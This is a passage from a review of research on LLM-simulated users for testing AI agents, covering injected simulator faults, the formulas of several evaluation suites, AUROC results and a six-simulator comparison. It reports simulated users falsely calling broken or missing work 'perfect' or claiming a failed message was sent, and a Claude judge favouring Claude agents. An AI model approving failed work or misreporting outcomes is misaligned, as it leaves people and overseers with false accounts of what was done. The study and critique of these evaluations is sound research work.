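The study compared its measures with three earlier suites, which it adapted to these sessions. SimulatorArena, from Dou and colleagues, has a language model compare simulated messages with real ones and rate the assistant. SWE-Together's measures cover the original user's requests and the number of corrections. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge. It doesn't compare the simulated user with a real one, so it can't reveal that the profile itself is wrong.

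| Fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts and asks for the next item | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Favours one agent | Excuses that agent's mistakes and praises it more warmly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Holds a grudge | Treats the real user's annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait | Detected | Detected | Detected |
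| Stops early | Ends after about half the real user's number of turns | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Says everything at once | States all its requirements in the first two messages | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Changes the goal | Pursues something similar, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Forgets requirements | Stops enforcing conditions that the real user had set | Missed | Missed | Detected |
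| Changes its manner | Writes in a contrasting style, such as bureaucratic prose | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Changes language | Switches from English to Chinese, or from any other language to English | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Debugs for the agent | Diagnoses problems in the code and proposes fixes | Detected | Detected | Detected |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults and VISTA five. Zhou and colleagues' own suite detected all ten.

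That perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team chose the faults and built the winning suite. Some faults came from earlier studies and others from the team's analysis of 442,516 real sessions and 20,100 replays. The team sorted the faults into the same three levels that its suite measures. Faults chosen by outsiders after the suite was finished would be a harder test.

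The detection rule also favours larger suites, since one successful measure is enough. The new suite has eight main measures and VISTA has three. Some differences between suites are also small. When the simulated user favoured one agent, agreement with the reference ranking of agents fell by 0.04 on the new measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's. Only the first drop counts as a detection, because the confidence interval for the second just reaches zero.

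### How the faults would distort a test of correction

A simulator that favours one agent corrects it less often than the others for the same mistakes, so that agent looks more capable than it is. A simulator that stops early may never give the correction, or may end the session before anyone can see whether the repair lasted.

A simulated user who debugs for the agent makes corrections too easy to follow. One real user, who had no coding background, wanted an aiming overlay for a video game and complained that its colour was "just like not updating". In a replay with the intact simulator, the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix in which file, and later supplied lines of code. The replay therefore tested only whether the agent could apply a fix that the real complaint would have required it to find. In a later comparison of simulators, Terra's messages contained code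 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did, so even the intact simulator had some of this fault.

### The user who says "perfect"

False approval is more serious because it removes the correction and leaves no sign that anything is missing. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes, and the simulated user objects to two and approves the rest. If the agent fixes both, it has accepted every correction it received, but eight mistakes remain.

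The intact simulator sometimes did this without instruction. In one recorded session, a user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. During the replays, the image tool failed for both agents. Agent A drew the logo and banner in code and delivered two image files. Agent B wrote prompts for the user to paste into another image generator and left its workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect", though it also asked Agent B for full details it could use directly. It never told Agent B that the images were missing.

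The existing measures were bad at detecting deliberate false approval. SimulatorArena counts as detecting it only because the simulated user's writing became less like the real user's, by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Its rating of the assistant rose by about one point out of ten, and all three VISTA scores also rose. SWE-Together's User Correction fell by about seven per replay, which the adapted version counts as an improvement. This is partly a misuse of the measure, since SWE-Together uses it to score agents, not simulators.

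Simulated users can also approve results they have made up. In a phone-support test by Jain and Sandhu, a simulated user said that a picture message had finally been sent, although the last check had shown a failure and nothing indicated that it had gone through.

People can be satisfied with failed work too. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations that received a satisfied rating (57.5%). The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a satisfied rating was almost no evidence of success. The raters were reading transcripts, and customers waiting for their own refunds might be more likely to notice a failure.

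Language models judged conversations more accurately when they had better evidence. On a larger set of conversations, one model saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. The agent had failed in 20.0% of the conversations this model accepted, compared with 40.2% overall. A model that saw only the conversation did little better than chance. But access to evidence doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will use it. In Zhou and colleagues' replays, the simulator sees the workspace at each turn.

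### Rankings, populations and individual users

The new suite scores simulators at three levels.

**Agreement on agent rankings.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the user's reactions, and each session gets a satisfaction total:

$$\text{satisfaction} = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}$$

N is the number of reactions of each type. Requests for more work and changes of direction count as zero. The suite adds up the totals for each agent, divides by the number of labelled reactions, ranks the agents by the result, and compares that ranking with one based on real users.

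This formula rewards false approval. If the user corrects an agent's mistake once, accepts the repair and stops, the session's total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or 0.33 after division by three reactions. If the user immediately accepts the broken version and stops, the total is 2, or 1 after division by two reactions. Stopping also earns a point when the user has given up. A fault in the simulator shows up only if it changes the ranking of agents.

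Four measures compare simulated users with real users as groups. They cover the mix of actions users take (such as reporting a bug or adding a request), habits such as message length, reactions to errors, and how much of the information comes from the user rather than the agent.

Language models check whether each simulated user matches the original user's goal, requirements and manner, including the standards that person used to judge the work.

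The last level can penalise sensible behaviour. In another session that also began with a request for help starting a YouTube channel, the simulated user chose digital mysteries as the topic, whereas the real user had chosen alternate history. VISTA and SWE-Together both gave full marks for keeping to the goal, while the new suite reported major drift. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success for their measure, but the opening request named no topic, and the real user seems to have picked one of the original agent's suggestions. A different agent might well have suggested others. *SWE-WhatIf*, described earlier, tries to avoid this problem by not requiring names that the original agent invented.

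### Feedback after an agent's error

The population measure closest to correction asks how much more negative users become after the agent makes an error. For a group q, either simulated or real users, the change is

$$\Delta_q = P_q(\text{negative} \mid \text{error}) - P_q(\text{negative} \mid \text{no error}),$$

and the simulator's score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}|}{2}\right).$$

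The probabilities cover only messages that a language model classifies as positive or negative. Bug reports, requests for changes and switches to another task count as negative, and telling the agent to go on counts as positive. Dividing by two keeps the score between 0 and 100, because the two changes can differ by as much as 2.

These invented figures show how it works:

| Users | Negative after an error | Negative otherwise | Change | Score |
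|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60% | 40% | 20 points | |
| Simulator that overreacts to errors | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 85 |
| Simulator that objects at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 90 |
| Simulator that approves almost everything | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 92.5 |

The first simulator's change differs from the real one by 30 points, or 0.30, so its score is 100 × (1 − 0.15) = 85. It is the only one that clearly responds to errors, yet it scores lowest. The simulator that approves almost everything scores highest because the formula compares only changes, not how often users object overall. Comparing the two percentages separately would show the problem, since real users object to 60% of the errors and this simulator objects to 10%.

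In the experiment, the simulator told to approve broken work similarly outscored the intact one on this measure in about 88% of draws, by 6.7 points on average, though the gap varied widely. The new suite detected false approval through other measures, mainly the mix of actions.

The formula also defines error narrowly. Software searches the agent's turn for failed commands and error messages. The agent may fix such an error before the user sees anything, in which case the user doesn't need to object. A program that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing doesn't count as an error.

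### When damage improves the score

Stopping early raised the simulator's score for its mix of actions by 18 points and its average population score by 7.7. The intact simulator talked more than real users, so cutting its sessions short made them more lifelike by these measures. The new suite detected the fault only at the individual level, where the intact replay won 56% of the pairs on the requirements measure, with ties counting as half.

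When half of the simulated users approved broken work and the rest were intact, the group's mix of actions scored higher than a fully intact group's in about 83% of comparisons, but when all of them approved broken work, it scored lower in every comparison.

The formula for this measure suggests why:

$$S_{\text{act}} = 100\sum_a \min(p_a^{\text{sim}},\, p_a^{\text{real}}),$$

where p_a is the share of messages that perform action a. Suppose there are only two actions, objecting and not objecting, and that real users object in 30% of their messages. An intact simulator that objects in 50% scores 80. One that approves almost everything and objects in only 5% scores 75. If each writes half of the messages, together they object in 27.5% and score 97.5. One half complains too much and the other too little, but the average looks almost perfect.

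This explanation requires the intact simulator to object more than real users do. Another result suggests that it does, because the false approvers' correction counts appear to have been closer to those in the original sessions. But in a separate study comparing simulated customers with 451 people, Zhou and colleagues found that language models push back less often than people. Whether a simulator objects too much or too little may therefore depend on the model, its instructions and the task.

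### Can anyone recognise a single bad replay?

A measure can differ on average between intact and damaged replays and still fail to identify individual bad ones. Zhou and colleagues tested for this using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen intact replay scores higher than a randomly chosen damaged one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

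For the five faults aimed at individual users, the new suite's best measure, which checks the user's manner and standards, reached only 0.62. The best measures from the earlier suites reached 0.52 to 0.55. If a developer with 1,000 intact and 1,000 damaged replays set the threshold so that 50 damaged ones passed, only 100 intact ones would pass.

The same measure separated real sessions from damaged replays much better, with an AUROC of 0.90. At the 5% threshold, it kept 68% of the real sessions. It therefore seems better at distinguishing people from simulators than good simulators from bad ones.

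Two human raters also struggled to pick the damaged replay from each pair, scoring 56% overall with "unsure" counted as half right. They did better when the user approved broken work, at 66%, but were at or near chance when the user stopped early or gave every requirement at once. They scored only 68% even on the change of language, which the researchers had included as an obvious fault, and they gave the same answer for just 10% of those pairs. That suggests a problem with the rating task, and the study therefore lacks the kind of human standard that Sai and colleagues had.

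### Six simulators on 351 sessions

Zhou and colleagues then used the suite to compare six simulators on 351 sessions from 348 people in 23 languages. Three of the simulators used the team's own profiles with different models. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Simulator | Agent rankings | Population | Individual users | Overall |
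|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Team's profiles, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Team's profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena was best at ranking agents, Sonnet 5 at matching the population and Terra at matching individuals. Sonnet 5 led SimulatorArena by only one point overall, which is too little to settle which is better. The team's simulators may have an advantage at the individual level, because their profiles list the goals, requirements and standards that the suite later checks.

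Across the six simulators, the rank correlation between the population score and the agent-ranking score is close to zero. Six are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who chose a simulator because it behaved like the average user could easily get one that ranks agents poorly. Even SimulatorArena's ranking of the nine agents had a Kendall's tau of 0.67, which means six of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order, assuming no ties. Sonnet 5's tau of 0.44 corresponds to ten wrong pairs.

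### The reference ranking has the same judge

The "right" order comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users, so any consistent mistake in its labels affects both rankings and can make them agree more than they should. In one recorded session, an agent explained that it couldn't produce the calling app the user wanted, and the user replied "ok". If Claude labelled such replies as acceptance, disappointed users would count as satisfied in both rankings.

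Relabelling the sessions with a model from another developer would be an easy way to check the labels. Bodhwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's ratings. That figure may not apply here, because Sonnet 4.6 labels users' messages and doesn't grade the agents' work.

Arena already has evidence that depends less on a language model's interpretation. It assigns models to sessions at random, gives users approve and disapprove buttons at every turn, and records which files they download. A ranking based on the buttons would be a more independent reference. Arena also measures "steerability", which its help page defines as how often a model produces a satisfactory fix after a user corrects it. If ranking agents by successful fixes gave the same order with simulated users as with real ones, that would support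 using simulated users to test correction much more directly than similar writing or similar overall satisfaction would.

Buttons still record opinions, and people may approve work that doesn't do what they asked. To measure false approval directly, researchers could plant a known fault in an agent's work, for example by removing the logo file from the finished package, and see whether the simulated user objects. Giving real users the same package would show how often people notice the fault.
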